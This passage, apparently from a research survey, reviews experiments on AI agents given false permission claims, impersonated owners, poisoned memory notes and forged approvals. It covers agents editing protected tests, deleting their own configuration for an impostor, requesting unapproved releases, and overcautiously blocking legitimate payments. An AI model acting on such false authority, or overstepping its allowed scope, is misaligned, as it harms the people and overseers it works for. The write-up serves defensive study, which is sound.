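- **Strict prompt, open tools.** The agent also has a command line, Python and a text editor.
- **Benchmark prompt, typed tools.** The wording comes from *ImpossibleBench* and tells the agent to stop if it finds a flawed test.

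The comparison between the claim and the precedent is uneven under the strict prompt, which includes a warning never to treat a peer's behaviour as authorization but no such warning about claims that permission was granted. The benchmark prompt contains neither warning.

### Protected edits

Each cell gives the number of episodes with a protected edit, out of the number of valid episodes.

| Model | Configuration | Default | Unpunished peer | Punished peer | False claim |
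|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | Strict, typed | 0/6 | 0/7 | 0/6 | 0/6 |
| Fable 5.1 | Strict, open | 0/7 | 0/7 | 0/7 | 0/7 |
| Fable 5.1 | Benchmark, typed | 0/7 | 0/7 | 0/7 | 0/7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Strict, typed | 0/7 | 0/7 | 0/7 | 0/7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Strict, open | 0/5 | 0/6 | 0/7 | 2/7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Benchmark, typed | 0/4 | 0/4 | 0/2 | 0/4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Strict, typed | 0/6 | 0/7 | 0/6 | 0/7 |
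| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Strict, open | 0/2 | 0/3 | 0/4 | 0/2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Benchmark, typed | 0/2 | 0/5 | 0/5 | 1/5 |

Fable made no protected edits in 81 episodes, 20 of which included the false claim. Zero edits in 20 episodes is compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%. Gemini's one protected edit deleted the contradictory assertions from the Scikit-learn test, but the agent restored them on its next turn, so a check of only the final files would have missed the edit.

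For Sol with open tools, the cue effect is 29 percentage points, but the 95% interval for 2 successes out of 7 is about 4% to 71%. The sample is also too small to show that peer precedent is harmless. Sol made no edits in its 13 peer episodes with open tools, which would not be surprising even if the true edit rate were 20%.

### Two edits and five deliberations

Zhang also recorded whether an agent deliberated, meaning that it considered editing the test as a real option, whether or not it then edited it. With open tools, Sol deliberated in five of the seven episodes with the false claim and in none of the other 18.

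Suppose the claim had no effect and Sol's two edits were equally likely to fall in any of the 25 episodes. Of the 300 possible pairs of episodes, 21 lie within the seven that had the claim, so the probability that both edits fell there is 0.07. The same calculation for the five episodes with deliberation gives 21/53,130, or 0.0004. Chance is therefore a reasonable explanation for the edits but a poor one for the deliberation.

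Both figures use a comparison group of 18 episodes that pools three different messages. The closest control is the default message alone, with five episodes. With only those five as the control, the probabilities are 0.32 for the edits and 0.03 for the deliberation. Adding the 13 peer episodes makes the result look stronger, but they are not neutral controls, because the strict prompt included an instruction for Sol to disregard peers.

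The calculation also treats the episodes as independent, although the same seven repairs recur under every message. It covers only the combination of model and configuration with the most edits, out of nine combinations. Multiplying each probability by nine roughly corrects for that selection and gives about 0.6 for the edits and 0.004 for the deliberation.

Gemini's edit adds some support for an effect on action. Of its 17 episodes with the benchmark prompt, 5 included the claim, and the edit came in one of those 5. Multiplying 5/17 by Sol's 0.07 gives a probability of about 0.02 that all three edits would fall in episodes with the claim by chance, without mixing the two models' episodes. Zhang also ran five harder repairs with the strict prompt and open tools. These produced one more protected edit, which Zhang describes as consistent with Sol's response to the false claim. A permission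 claim probably leads to some edits, but the experiment can't show how many.

The evidence on deliberation is statistically stronger, but the measure is more subjective because Zhang judged deliberation by hand from the agent's visible reasoning and messages, whereas software can detect a write to a file. A message that offers permission also gives the agent a reason to discuss it, so deliberation should rise somewhat even if the agent was never likely to act.

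The number of episodes with deliberation is slightly uncertain. Zhang's table lists five, two of which ended in an edit, but according to the text, three of the seven episodes had neither deliberation nor an edit, which would leave at most four with deliberation. With four, the chance probability would be 0.003, which is still low. The coding may also miss cases, since no deliberation is recorded for Gemini's edit.

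With typed tools, Sol deliberated in one of seven episodes with the claim and made no edits. Zhang suggests that easier tools may help turn an option the agent is already considering into an action. The data fit at least as well with easier tools making Sol more likely to deliberate in the first place, since it deliberated in five episodes with them. Sol made edits in two of those five episodes and not in the one with typed tools, but these are far too few to compare. The typed prompt also describes the patch tool as only for source code within scope, which may have led Sol to dismiss the option early.

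### How the three models treated the source of the claim

Fable most directly addressed where the permission came from and whether its source could grant it. Under the strict prompt, it reasoned that the claim's source could not override a restriction in the system prompt, and it escalated to a human in all 13 episodes with the claim. Under the benchmark prompt, it either cited the instruction to stop or called the claim social engineering. It never escalated there, which is reasonable because the prompt had told it to stop.

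Gemini treated the claim as an attack. With the strict prompt, it labeled the grant deceptive, and it refused outright in 7 of 9 episodes. It similarly described the unpunished peer as a "tempting trap". This suspicion works well against a forgery, but it doesn't depend on checking who is entitled to give permission, and Gemini might be just as suspicious of a genuine grant. Zhang didn't test one, so the experiment can't distinguish an agent that checks authority well from one that refuses every exception.

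Sol treated the peer's behaviour as irrelevant to the repair but weighed the claimed permission against the standing rule. In the Django task, it used the network to find the project's real fix, confirmed that the fix worked, and only then edited the contradictory test. The legitimate work was already done, and only that test still prevented a pass.

The false claim also seems to have made Sol less likely to consult a human. Under the strict prompt, it escalated in 10 of 39 episodes without the claim and in none of the 14 with it. If the claim had no effect, a gap this large would arise about 3% of the time, so the evidence is only suggestive. If the effect is real, it is unfortunate, because a human could have told Sol that nobody had given permission.

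Providers reveal different amounts of their models' reasoning, so these descriptions are more reliable as accounts of what each agent wrote than as a comparison of how the models think.

### A larger comparison with peer precedent

In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) compared permission and precedent on twelve other models, with 25 trials for each combination of conditions. The agent is a company's purchasing assistant. A state environmental regulation covers purchases over $1,000 from suppliers without a certificate, and certified suppliers cost nearly twice as much. Compliance here means choosing a certified supplier, so a cue that gets the agent to break the rule lowers compliance.

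In one condition, a note from the procurement director authorizes the agent to use whichever supplier makes the most sense. With this note, compliance fell to 0% in 15 of the 48 combinations of model and fine size. In another condition, the user mentions that a different office bought from an uncertified supplier and escaped an audit. This significantly lowered compliance in only two models, by 41 points in Nemotron 3 Super and 28 in Grok 4.1 Fast.

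The difference is in the same direction as Zhang's result, but the director's note was in the system prompt and the story about the other office was in the user's message, so the channel could account for part of it. The director may well have written the note, so it isn't a forgery in the usual sense, but a procurement director can't waive a state regulation.

Claims of authority in the user's own message were generally less effective than urgency, as in *ChatInject*. With a small fine and a neutrally worded rule, a request for fast delivery reduced every model's compliance to 9% or less. When the employee bluntly stated that they were overriding the regulation, compliance was 67% for GPT-OSS-120B and 12% for Qwen 3.5 Flash. However, the urgent message also gave the agent a practical reason to exclude both certified suppliers, because it pointed out that they would take too long.

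### False permissions in an agent's memory

Zhang's agents were given the false permission in the current conversation. An agent with long-term memory may find a false permission in its own notes, even if nobody has tried to deceive it. Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol (2026), in *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering*, measured how often this happens. In their setup, one model keeps notes on an organisation's changing permissions. A second model later receives a request and can consult only those notes. A hidden program uses the full history to determine what is actually allowed.

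In one example, a buyer may spend up to $6,000 on lunches and coffee from a caterer. An approver later limits the permission to lunches. Then an accounting record, which cannot grant permission, lists the caterer under "lunches and reception refreshments". The first model adds the refreshments to its notes, and the second orders them.

The researchers tested seven models as note-keepers in purchasing, cybersecurity and finance. When a model updated structured notes step by step, without rereading the earlier history, it created false permissions for up to 45.4% of unauthorised requests. The second model acted on a false permission in 99.0% of trials. When the researchers corrected only the notes, it took the unauthorised action in 1 of 390 trials.

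The 99.0% figure shows that using a better model to take the action won't help if the notes it is given are wrong. It doesn't show that the second model was gullible, because that model had no other evidence, and Cerruti and colleagues had deliberately chosen two models that made no mistakes with correct notes.

A further test comes close to measuring a cue effect, because the histories differed only in how often later messages repeated a permission that was no longer in force. False permissions arose for 0.5% of unauthorised requests with no repetitions, 17.5% with two and 13.4% with four. Repetition by people with no authority added 13 to 17 percentage points, but four repetitions did not add more than two.

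An agent's records of its own actions can have a similar effect. When the researchers fed these action records back into the notes, the note-keepers created 171 permission records that cited no other source, compared with 4 when they received neutral notices. However, unauthorised actions rose by less than three points. The larger effect was on legitimate actions, which ended 14.3 points below the control.

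One defence kept a permission only if every source cited for it had the right to grant it. This reduced unauthorised actions from 23.5% to 7.3%, but it also reduced legitimate ones from 93.1% to 53.2%, partly because it deleted valid permissions that also cited a colleague. Another defence, telling the note-keeper to record only permissions from authorised approvers, worked well in purchasing and finance but nearly doubled unauthorised actions in cybersecurity, from 10.5% to 20.4%. The cybersecurity errors came mostly from failed updates that left old permissions in place, and the instruction made these failures more common.

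Rebuilding the notes from the full history after every three updates worked better. On average, unauthorised actions fell from 27.7% to 4.3% and legitimate ones rose slightly, although the note-keeper had to read up to three times as much text. But the benefit can fade quickly. In one small purchasing test, the rate was 2.5% when the rebuild came last and 48.1% when two ordinary updates followed it.

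Memory can also help an attacker by removing the source of a claim. An outsider's remark can then come back later as a fact about the user, with no suspicious wording for the agent to notice. Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, built 350 pairs of histories in which the same statement came either from the user or from a source with no right to authorise the later action. Across 49 combinations of memory system and model, an average of 17.8% of the statements without authority were stored as if they had more authority than they did. In a separate test, seven models given notes that omitted the source took the unauthorised action 50.3% of the time on average. Labels that recorded each note's authority reduced the rate of unauthorised actions in a complete system from 16.9% to 0.0%, with almost no change in legitimate tasks completed.

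### Observed cases of owner impersonation

In the February 2026 study *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues let twenty researchers try to break a group of agents that had email, file access and accounts on the chat service Discord. The resulting cases are observational and have no matched controls, and the study team says it did not set out to estimate failure rates.

In one case, a researcher changed their Discord display name to that of Chris, the owner of Ash, an agent running on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5. In a channel where Ash had already found this person suspicious, it noticed that the account's permanent user ID didn't match Chris's and refused. The researcher then opened a new private channel under the same false name. Ash accepted the name there and, on request, deleted its memory and configuration files and reassigned administrator access.

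The private channel did not include the earlier conversation, so Ash no longer had grounds for suspicion. It could still have checked the user ID, and Shapira and colleagues suggest putting the owner's ID in the agent's system instructions. Several researchers had tried to impersonate the owner before this attempt succeeded, so the case shows that the attack is possible but not that it usually works. One of the researchers later used the same method to make Ash email its contacts about an invented emergency.

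Other false claims failed. An agent rejected more than 14 variations on made-up configuration commands and privilege tags, saying that "fake authority tags don't grant authority". Two agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 also rejected an email whose sender claimed to be their owner, Andy, and said that an impostor had taken over his accounts. They were right to reject it, but their check was poor because they asked Andy's Discord account to confirm his identity, and an impostor in control of that account would have given the same answer.

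## A peer agent that calls itself the verification coordinator

Boots (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web*, ran a controlled test in which a peer agent claimed to be the verification coordinator and asked for something it had no right to approve. This claim is similar to the owner impersonations on Discord. It made no measurable difference, but the recipient refused one kind of request every time and granted the other every time, so the tests had little chance of detecting an effect. Reminding the recipient of an earlier agreement, by contrast, more than doubled its unauthorised requests.

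### A simulated exchange of services

Boots built a simulation, the Agent Service Exchange and Evidence Commons, in which agents help one another prepare short briefings. The Exchange offers services to agents, and the Commons stores their reports with authors, citations and earlier versions. A coordinator prepares each briefing and decides whether it is ready. It can ask a researcher for information, a verifier to check that information and a publisher to release the briefing. A separate sender agent has the task of getting the coordinator to overstep its instructions.

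All the agents run on Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, with written reasoning turned off and the temperature set to zero. Each agent has a separate conversation. Half the briefings describe an event (its date, location and capacity), and half describe a resource (its type, location and quantity).

Ordinary software holds the official records and the user's permissions, and no agent can alter either. The coordinator can see the current permission, so it has the information to reject a false claim. Boots counts two main errors. The first is unsupported verification, where the coordinator marks a claim as verified without the required record or citation. The second is an unauthorised request, where it asks for an action the user hasn't approved, such as external release. A gateway blocks every unauthorised request, but Boots still counts them because a system without the gateway might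 have carried them out.

### Two tests of the claimed office

In the first test, the peer asks the coordinator to verify a figure, such as a venue's capacity, when the official record is missing. One version of the message adds a clause in which the peer calls itself the "verification coordinator" and certifies the figure. The second test adds an authority clause to a request for a release that the user hasn't approved. The software assembles the versions with and without the clause from the same parts, so the facts, requested action, evidence and permissions stay fixed.

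| Situation | Error counted | Without the clause | With the clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official record missing | Unsupported verification | 0/60 | 0/60 |
| Release not approved | Unauthorised request | 60/60 | 60/60 |

The second result could not have shown the clause increasing requests for unapproved release, because the coordinator made them in every case without it. The test could have detected only a decrease, if the clause had made the coordinator suspicious. When the user had approved the release, the coordinator also completed the task in all 60 cases of each version, so it seems to have requested release whether or not it had permission.

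The first result, a floor of zero cases in 60, is slightly more informative because the clause had room to raise the rate. It is compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%, so a large effect on this request is unlikely. But the model may almost never grant this request, whoever makes it. The coordinator had instructions to leave a value blank and mark it uncertain if the evidence was missing, and in 140 preliminary episodes the agents met the criteria for handling evidence every time. Boots required a high success rate on the relevant skills before running a comparison, which is a sensible check of competence but favours situations where the model rarely makes the error under study.

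The floor also depends on the setup. In another condition, where the coordinator never used the research and verification services, it verified unsupported claims in 38 of 60 episodes. In a follow-up with twelve agents, *Networked Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web* (Boots, 2026) found unsupported verification in 45 of 60 cases when one publisher supplied three reports with a false claim. Neither result measures the effect of a claimed role, but both show that Qwen3-4B can make this error often. Testing the authority clause in such a setting would have been more informative.

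One outcome of the first test did leave room for scores to rise or fall. In the resource briefings, the coordinator sometimes marked the missing value as uncertain but still declared the whole briefing ready. It made the correct decision in 24 of 30 cases without the clause and 25 of 30 with it. This is weak evidence that the clause did little harm here, since a moderate effect could easily go undetected in 30 cases.

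*Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026) reports that appeals to authority raised compliance from 25% to 35% in three newer models. The study used requests that the models sometimes granted, so that compliance had room to rise or fall. The appeals came from users seeking forbidden information, so the size of the effect may not apply to peer agents.

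A model can also respond to authority internally without changing its action. Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection*, gave Qwen3-4B a statement that pointed to the wrong action and changed only a label that described its source as trusted or untrusted. The statement lowered the model's score for the correct choice by 1.94 more log-odds units when the label was "trusted" than when it was "untrusted" (95% interval 1.38 to 2.54). Yet in a related test, changing the label on such a statement changed only 0.8% of 1,350 choices. The model's baseline error rate was 3.6%, so it may have been too confident in the correct choice for the label to change its action. An explicit label isn't the same cue as a claimed office, but the result is a reason not to assume that a model ignored the source when its actions don't change.

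### An appeal to an earlier agreement

Boots had more success with a different cue. Before the peer asked for the release, the recipient agreed only to prepare a cited briefing and obtain a separate review of the evidence. The peer then either asked it to consider the proposal on its merits or used the agreement to argue for the release. The agreement was the same in both versions and gave no permission to release anything.

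The appeal raised the number of cases with an unauthorised request from 26 of 60 (43.3%) to 58 of 60 (96.7%), a cue effect of 53.3 percentage points (95% interval 41.7 to 65.0). It added an unauthorised request in 32 cases and removed one in none. The rate rose from 56.7% to 100% for event briefings and from 30.0% to 93.3% for resource briefings. In every case, the recipient still completed the required work and reached a correct, supported conclusion about the briefing's contents, so checking the briefing alone would have missed the unauthorised requests.

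The appeal multiplied the odds of an unauthorised request by about 38. If the model verified unsupported claims once in 2,000 cases, the same increase in odds would raise the rate to just under 2%, and a test of 60 cases would contain no such verifications about a third of the time. The first authority test could therefore have missed even a cue this strong.

A peer's claimed title and its appeal to the recipient's earlier agreement are different reasons to comply. The recipient could check the title against a list of roles. The agreement is real but covers less than the peer implies, and checking the peer's identity or title would not reveal this. To notice it, the recipient has to compare the requested action with what it agreed to do and, more importantly, with what the user has permitted.

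The two messages are not perfectly matched, because the appeal replaces the neutral sentence instead of adding to it. In the neutral sentence, the sender invites the recipient to judge the proposal on its merits, which might make the recipient more careful. In the pair Boots published, the text of the appeal also mentions the external release, while the neutral version names that action only in a separate data field. Some of the 53 points could come from these differences.

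Both versions also include a data field in which the peer marks the release as approved, which contradicts the user's actual permission. The 43.3% baseline was therefore measured with one forged authority cue already present. Boots did not test the messages without this field, so its contribution is unknown.

Two further conditions make the result harder to interpret.

| Earlier exchange and final message | Unauthorised requests | Required services completed |
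|---|---|---|
| No earlier exchange | 60/60 | 60/60 |
| Recipient only acknowledged the peer | 4/60 | 0/60 |
| Limited agreement, neutral sentence | 26/60 | 60/60 |
| Limited agreement, appeal to it | 58/60 | 60/60 |

With no earlier exchange, the recipient made an unauthorised request every time, so an attacker would have gained nothing by first obtaining an agreement and then appealing to it. The agreement described a narrow and careful job, which may have made the recipient more cautious, and the appeal may then have removed most of that caution. Boots warns that the comparison with no earlier exchange can't establish this, because it changes the whole preceding conversation.

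Other models also become less compliant after an earlier exchange. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, asked nine commercial models for critical opinions about institutions. After answering a harmless factual question on the same topic, all nine complied less often, by 3.7 to 34.5 percentage points. The requests came from a user and involved no permissions, so the similarity is only suggestive.

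In the acknowledgment condition, the recipient skipped the required services and verified unsupported claims in 38 of 60 episodes, and it completed no task safely. Counting only unauthorised requests would make this condition look safe.

### Showing where a report came from

Boots also tested whether better information would protect the coordinator, using 80 attacks and 80 matched legitimate tasks. Every version showed the authenticated identity of each report's source. The second version also showed each claim's provenance, meaning the earlier reports and original sources it came from. The third provided instructions to check evidence and permissions, and results from trusted software that had checked whether the records supported each claim.

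| Information given to the coordinator | Errors under attack | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticated source only | 38/80 (47.5%) | 80/80 |
| Provenance | 61/80 (76.25%) | 80/80 |
| Evidence and scope checks | 12/80 (15.0%) | 80/80 |

Provenance made the coordinator less safe, raising errors by 28.75 percentage points (95% interval 16.25 to 40.00), although nothing in a report's history gave permission to release it. Perhaps a documented history makes a report look more official, but Boots could not determine the reason from the recipients' explanations. The result applies to one way of displaying provenance to one model, and provenance may still help with other tasks, such as tracing the origin of a false claim.

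The evidence and scope checks reduced errors by 61.25 percentage points (50.00 to 71.25) compared with provenance. Boots had planned this comparison, but it makes the checks look unusually effective because provenance had raised the error rate. Compared with the first version, the checks reduced errors by 32.5 points. Most of the remaining errors were in event briefings, with 11 of 40 wrong, compared with 1 of 40 resource briefings.

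The test can't show which part of the combined checks helped. All the errors in the three versions were unauthorised requests, so there were no unsupported verifications for the evidence checks to prevent. The instructions about permission may have helped, but the verified evidence might also have made the coordinator more careful in general, or the longer and more detailed input might have made the difference.

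The twelve-agent follow-up gives some reason to doubt that a reminder about permission is enough. After a misleading report had spread, Boots sent corrections to all the agents, and in some runs also restated the user's permission and told the agents to check each action against it. The coordinators made unauthorised requests in 90 of 90 cases with the reminder, and in every case without it. This null result is more informative than the one for claimed office, because a 100% baseline leaves plenty of room for a defence to lower the rate. But the reminder came after the agents had made their decisions, and the workflow was more complex, so the same words might work better at the start of a simpler task.

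Liao and colleagues tested a written rule about which sources have authority. With the rule, errors caused by untrusted statements fell from 5.1% to 3.0% on Qwen3-4B and from 20.8% to 2.7% on a Mistral model, but they did not fall on DeepSeek-V2-Lite.

The evidence and scope checks did not visibly interfere with legitimate work. The coordinator completed all 80 legitimate tasks with each version, including 40 in which the user had approved the release and the coordinator had to request it. An agent that refused every release would have failed those 40. Even with no failures in 80 tasks, the statistical bound allows for a loss of up to 4.58 percentage points, which is within the 5-point limit Boots had set in advance.

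### One small model and two tasks

The 60 or 80 cases in each comparison are variations on two fictional briefings, so they show only how consistently Qwen3-4B responds to these tasks. Qwen3-4B has far fewer parameters than the leading models of 2026, and Boots tested it without written reasoning. It requested an unapproved release in every case, which may be a weakness that larger models don't share.

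An earlier exchange can have opposite effects on different models. In Jordan's main experiment, each model refused a large request and then received a smaller version of it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 complied with the smaller request 65.8% of the time, up from 29.3% when asked for it directly, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro complied 1.7% of the time, down from 24.7%. Appealing to an earlier agreement is a different technique, but there is little reason to assume its effect on Qwen3-4B would carry over to other models.

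Boots did not test paraphrases of the authority clause or vary the order of the information. A more specific title or a clause placed next to the request for release might have had a different effect. Boots also never combined the claimed office with the provenance display or the extra checks, so the experiment can't show whether either would change the coordinator's response to such a claim.

Finally, every peer was authenticated under its real identity. The authority tests therefore cover a known service that claims more authority than it has, unlike the Discord case, where an outsider used the owner's name. Boots did not compare authenticated peers with unauthenticated ones, but *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (2026) tested a source-identity cue against an unsigned claim.

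## Payment approvals: authority wording, verified identity and valid permission

In *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues distinguish between delivering a message about a payment, being entitled to approve the payment, and making it. In their example, an agent receives the claim "the expense is approved" and can either reimburse the expense, which changes the company's ledger, or ask for confirmation first. Another agent that relays the claim gains no power to approve anything by doing so. If the company's rule requires two of three qualified approvers, two different approvers must sign, however many agents relayed the message. Even after they sign, the ledger changes only when the payment tool carries out the agent's request, so the tool can run its own check first.

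Rearranging the relays that delivered a message had no large effect on any of four models when the final message was identical. Results varied by model when the relays could rewrite the message. In one comparison of two arrangements over 30 tasks, the rate of protected actions (those that need approval) on false claims fell by 33 percentage points with GPT-5.4 and by 17 with Claude Sonnet 5. It stayed level with Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super and rose by 7 points with Llama 4 Maverick. Both the arrangement and the wording changed in this comparison, so it can't separate their effects.

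### Paired worlds

Each task has two versions, which the researchers call worlds. The official record contains the approval in the true world but not in the false world. The agent receives the same claim in both and can't see the record. The researchers count how often the agent chooses the protected action in each world.

In a hypothetical example, adding a cue raises payments from 40% to 70%, both when the claims are true and when they are false. The agent has become more willing to pay in general, because nothing it received could distinguish true claims from false ones. Looking only at the true claims could make it seem more useful. Likewise, if payments fell in both cases, the agent would have become more reluctant to pay, not better at detecting false claims.

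The design also gives a rough idea of chance variation. Since the agent has the same information in both worlds, any difference between its two rates should be noise.

### Five versions of the claim

The main experiment on cues used 60 tasks, two worlds, five versions of the message and three models, for 1,800 calls. In each call the model chose an action, but no tool carried it out.

The first version is an unsigned claim, which the others add to. The authority wording version adds official-sounding language without evidence to support it. The verified identity version presents the sender's identity as verified but grants no permission for the action. Another version adds information about the claim's origin that is out of date or applies to something else. The last version, intended as a neutral control, adds similarly formatted metadata unrelated to authority.

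Each cell gives the percentage of cases in which the model chose the protected action, first for false claims and then for true ones.

| Message | Claude Sonnet 5 | Nemotron 3 Super | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsigned claim | 0.0 / 0.0 | 50.0 / 56.7 | 98.3 / 95.0 |
| Authority wording | 0.0 / 0.0 | 50.0 / 46.7 | 98.3 / 98.3 |
| Verified identity | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 98.3 / 98.3 |
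| Stale or out-of-scope origin | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 46.7 / 48.3 |
| Metadata without authority | 0.0 / 0.0 | 83.3 / 83.3 | 95.0 / 98.3 |

Authority wording had a cue effect of zero on false claims for all three models. For Llama, this is almost no evidence that the wording has no effect, because Llama already acted on 59 of 60 unsigned false claims. Claude's rate could have risen substantially and didn't, but Claude never acted on any version, so it may be too cautious for this test to reveal a small effect. The same difficulty arises with the claimed office in Boots's service exchange.

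Nemotron, the most informative case, acted on 30 of 60 false claims both with and without the authority wording. If the calls were independent, the 95% interval for the difference would extend about 18 points either side of zero, so a moderate effect in either direction remains possible. On true claims, its rate was 10 points lower with the wording. This is little more than the 6.7-point gap between its two rates for unsigned claims, a gap that should be pure noise.

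### The unsigned message already claims approval

These results measure what official wording adds to a claim of approval, but not the effect of the claim itself, because every version includes it. *Silence Is Endorsement* (Hu, 2026) includes a baseline without the claim, but it tests a different kind of model, a monitor that decides whether to approve an action another agent proposes.

Hu wrote 40 risky actions that would be legitimate with proper authorization, such as giving a contractor access to an analytics dashboard. Adding the sentence "this action is authorized" raised average approval on all 11 monitors by 8 to 96 percentage points, with a mean increase of 42 points. Putting the word "VERIFIED" in front of that sentence then changed approval by less than 6 points on every monitor.

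The size of Hu's effect is partly due to the question, because the monitors had to judge whether an action was safe and authorized, and the added sentence directly stated that it was authorized. Most of the monitors were also small open models. But the claim also raised approval of harmful requests taken from two independent benchmarks. Averaged over nine models, approval rose from 15.6% to 29.8% on one benchmark and from 53.0% to 73.5% on the other.

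Marking a claim as unverified had a stronger effect than marking it as verified, though only on some models. DeepSeek-V4-Flash approved 6.0% of actions when the note attributed the claim to a planning agent and marked it "UNVERIFIED", compared with 98.5% for the bare claim. Mistral-7B approved every action either way. Naming the source without giving a status was much less effective. Qwen2.5-14B approved 16% of actions when the label was "UNVERIFIED" and 87% when it was "requester-reported".

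### Verified identity and the control that failed

Verified identity lowered Nemotron's approval rate from 50% to 0% on false claims and from 56.7% to 0% on true ones. Chance can't plausibly explain changes this large. But since the rate fell for both kinds of claim, Nemotron became less likely to approve payments overall and no better at recognising false claims. In a real company, it would also have held up every genuine reimbursement.

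Claude's rate was already zero, so a verified identity could not lower it. Llama's rate on false claims stayed at 98.3% even with a verified identity. Stale or out-of-scope information about the claim's origin cut Llama's rate by about half, so Llama did respond to some of the added text.

The metadata control makes it hard to conclude that Nemotron correctly treats identity as different from permission. The metadata conferred no authority, and if the control had been neutral, Nemotron would have acted about as often as it did on unsigned claims. Its rate of acting rose to 83.3% in both worlds, an increase of 33 points on false claims.

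Nemotron evidently responds to some property of the added text other than authority. It may have treated structured metadata as supporting evidence, while the identity note may have drawn attention to the missing permission, but nobody has tested either explanation. The anomaly also makes the size of the identity effect uncertain, since it is −50 points relative to the unsigned claim and −83 relative to the control with similar formatting. Testing several different neutral notes on the same tasks would show whether the format or this particular metadata caused the rise.

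Source labels usually change fewer decisions than this. Across the open models that Liao and colleagues tested, switching a statement's label between trusted and untrusted changed the action in 5.4% of cases when the statement supported a wrong action and 1.7% when it supported the right one. Most of their tasks included enough other evidence to settle the choice, whereas the payment agents had only the claim.

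### Authenticated delegation

An earlier experiment by Zhu and colleagues seems to contradict the result for verified identity. In 24 tasks, Claude and Nemotron took protected actions on false claims 33 to 42 percentage points more often with a signed delegation than with an unsigned claim.

The signed delegation both authenticated the sender and gave the sender authority to approve, so the rise could be a response to the identity, the authority, or the combination. In the later experiment, the verified identity came without that authority. But the tasks also differed, so subtracting one result from the other would not give the effect of delegation alone.

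A fair test would try identity and delegation separately and together on the same tasks. Without that test, we can't be sure, but delegation probably caused most of the increase, because identity alone raised neither model's rate in the later experiment.

Part of the increase was also reasonable, because an agent with good evidence of a sender's right to approve has a better reason to act on the sender's word. The claim was false in half of the cases, but the agent had no way to discover that. Obeying an official tone is different, because tone gives no evidence of a right to approve.

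### Requested and committed actions

When a model chooses to pay, the payment goes through only if the tool accepts it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) makes the same distinction between the model, which proposes an action, and the surrounding system, which must decide whether to allow it.

Zhu and colleagues measured both stages in 48 tasks. The agents had proofs of approval, which are records signed with the approvers' secret keys. Before carrying out a protected action, the tool checked three things:

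1. The proof covers this exact action, claim and object, including the object's current version and the permitted scope.
2. The proof is recent, and nobody is replaying an old one.
3. Enough different, qualified approvers have signed it.

Each model received 240 false claims with invalid proofs. Nemotron requested the protected action in 52.1% of cases (95% interval 39.2% to 64.6%) and Llama in 54.2% (42.1% to 65.8%). GPT-5.4 did so in 0.8% and Claude in none. The tool carried out none of the requests.

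The result is zero because the tool rejects every invalid proof by rule, so it does not show whether the models recognised the problem. The request rates still matter, as they did with Boots's gateway, because reporting only completed payments would make Nemotron look as careful as Claude.

The tool refused 257 requests. After every refusal, the agent received an up-to-date official record and chose a safe next step. Refusal therefore need not prevent an agent from proceeding safely, at least when it comes with the correct information.

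Models can detect some invalid proofs by reading them. In a separate test of ten defects on 30 tasks, replaying an old proof reduced requests by 73.3 points for GPT-5.4, 40.0 for Claude, 33.3 for Nemotron and 3.3 for Llama. Replay was the only defect that had a large effect on at least three models. A model can read a date or an approver's name, but a forged signature may look the same as a genuine one in the text it receives, so only the tool can verify the signature.

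### Where the check gets its rules

A permission check can also block legitimate work. *MasDrift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of supplying the rules, using 600 office tasks with no attacker. In each task, the user reserved certain actions for later approval. For example, an agent may prepare a batch of vendor payments but must not issue them.

The first method compared every tool call with a policy derived from the user's original request. It reduced unauthorised actions in all six model configurations and lowered task completion by 1.6 points overall. The second method passed the policy from agent to agent, and each agent could narrow but not widen it. This eliminated unauthorised actions but, depending on the configuration, blocked up to 54.5% of necessary calls and cut task completion by up to 36.3 points.

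According to Xu and colleagues, the delegating agents could not foresee what the later work would require, so they narrowed the permissions too far. A rule against widening authority is therefore safe, but it can block much of the legitimate work when LLMs decide how much authority to pass on. In the first method, an LLM derives the policy and can misread the request. In the main tests, the researchers automatically approved any call that the check flagged for confirmation, so a system with a human reviewer might perform differently.

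### False claims with valid proofs

The payment tool can verify that the required approvers signed a claim, but not that the claim is true. An attacker who controls enough approvers' keys can attach a valid proof to a false claim. Zhu and colleagues call the smallest number of keys needed the authority cut. It is one if the rule requires one signature and two if it requires two.

They tested this on Llama in 80 tasks. No false claim led to a completed action when fewer keys were compromised than the cut, but every false claim did once the number reached the cut. The tool also allowed every legitimate action. Requiring a second approver therefore makes an attack harder only if the two keys are independent. If an attacker can get both from one stolen laptop, the attack is no harder than stealing a single approver's key.

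Valid proofs can also affect a model that does not respond to other cues. In another experiment, Claude never chose the protected action on false claims when the attacker had too few keys to produce a valid proof. It chose the action on 40.0% of false claims when one compromised key was enough, and on 33.3% when the rule required two specific approvers and both were compromised. Under a rule that accepted any two of three approvers, Claude acted on 3.3% of false claims but also on only 0.8% of true ones, which looks more like a general tendency not to act under that rule than successful detection. Nemotron chose the protected action on 40% to 50% of false claims even with no compromised keys, so a valid proof made less difference to it.

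In a similar example from *PCM* (Ghosh, 2026), one agent asks another to refund $120 and reports that a person named Alice approved refunds of up to $200 for the order. The first agent's signature proves who sent the message, but the agent could sign a false report. Ghosh's protocol instead requires evidence, including a record of the approval, from a log that the sending agent can't write to. The approval must match the actual action, because an agent could name a harmless file-reading request to look like an approved refund.

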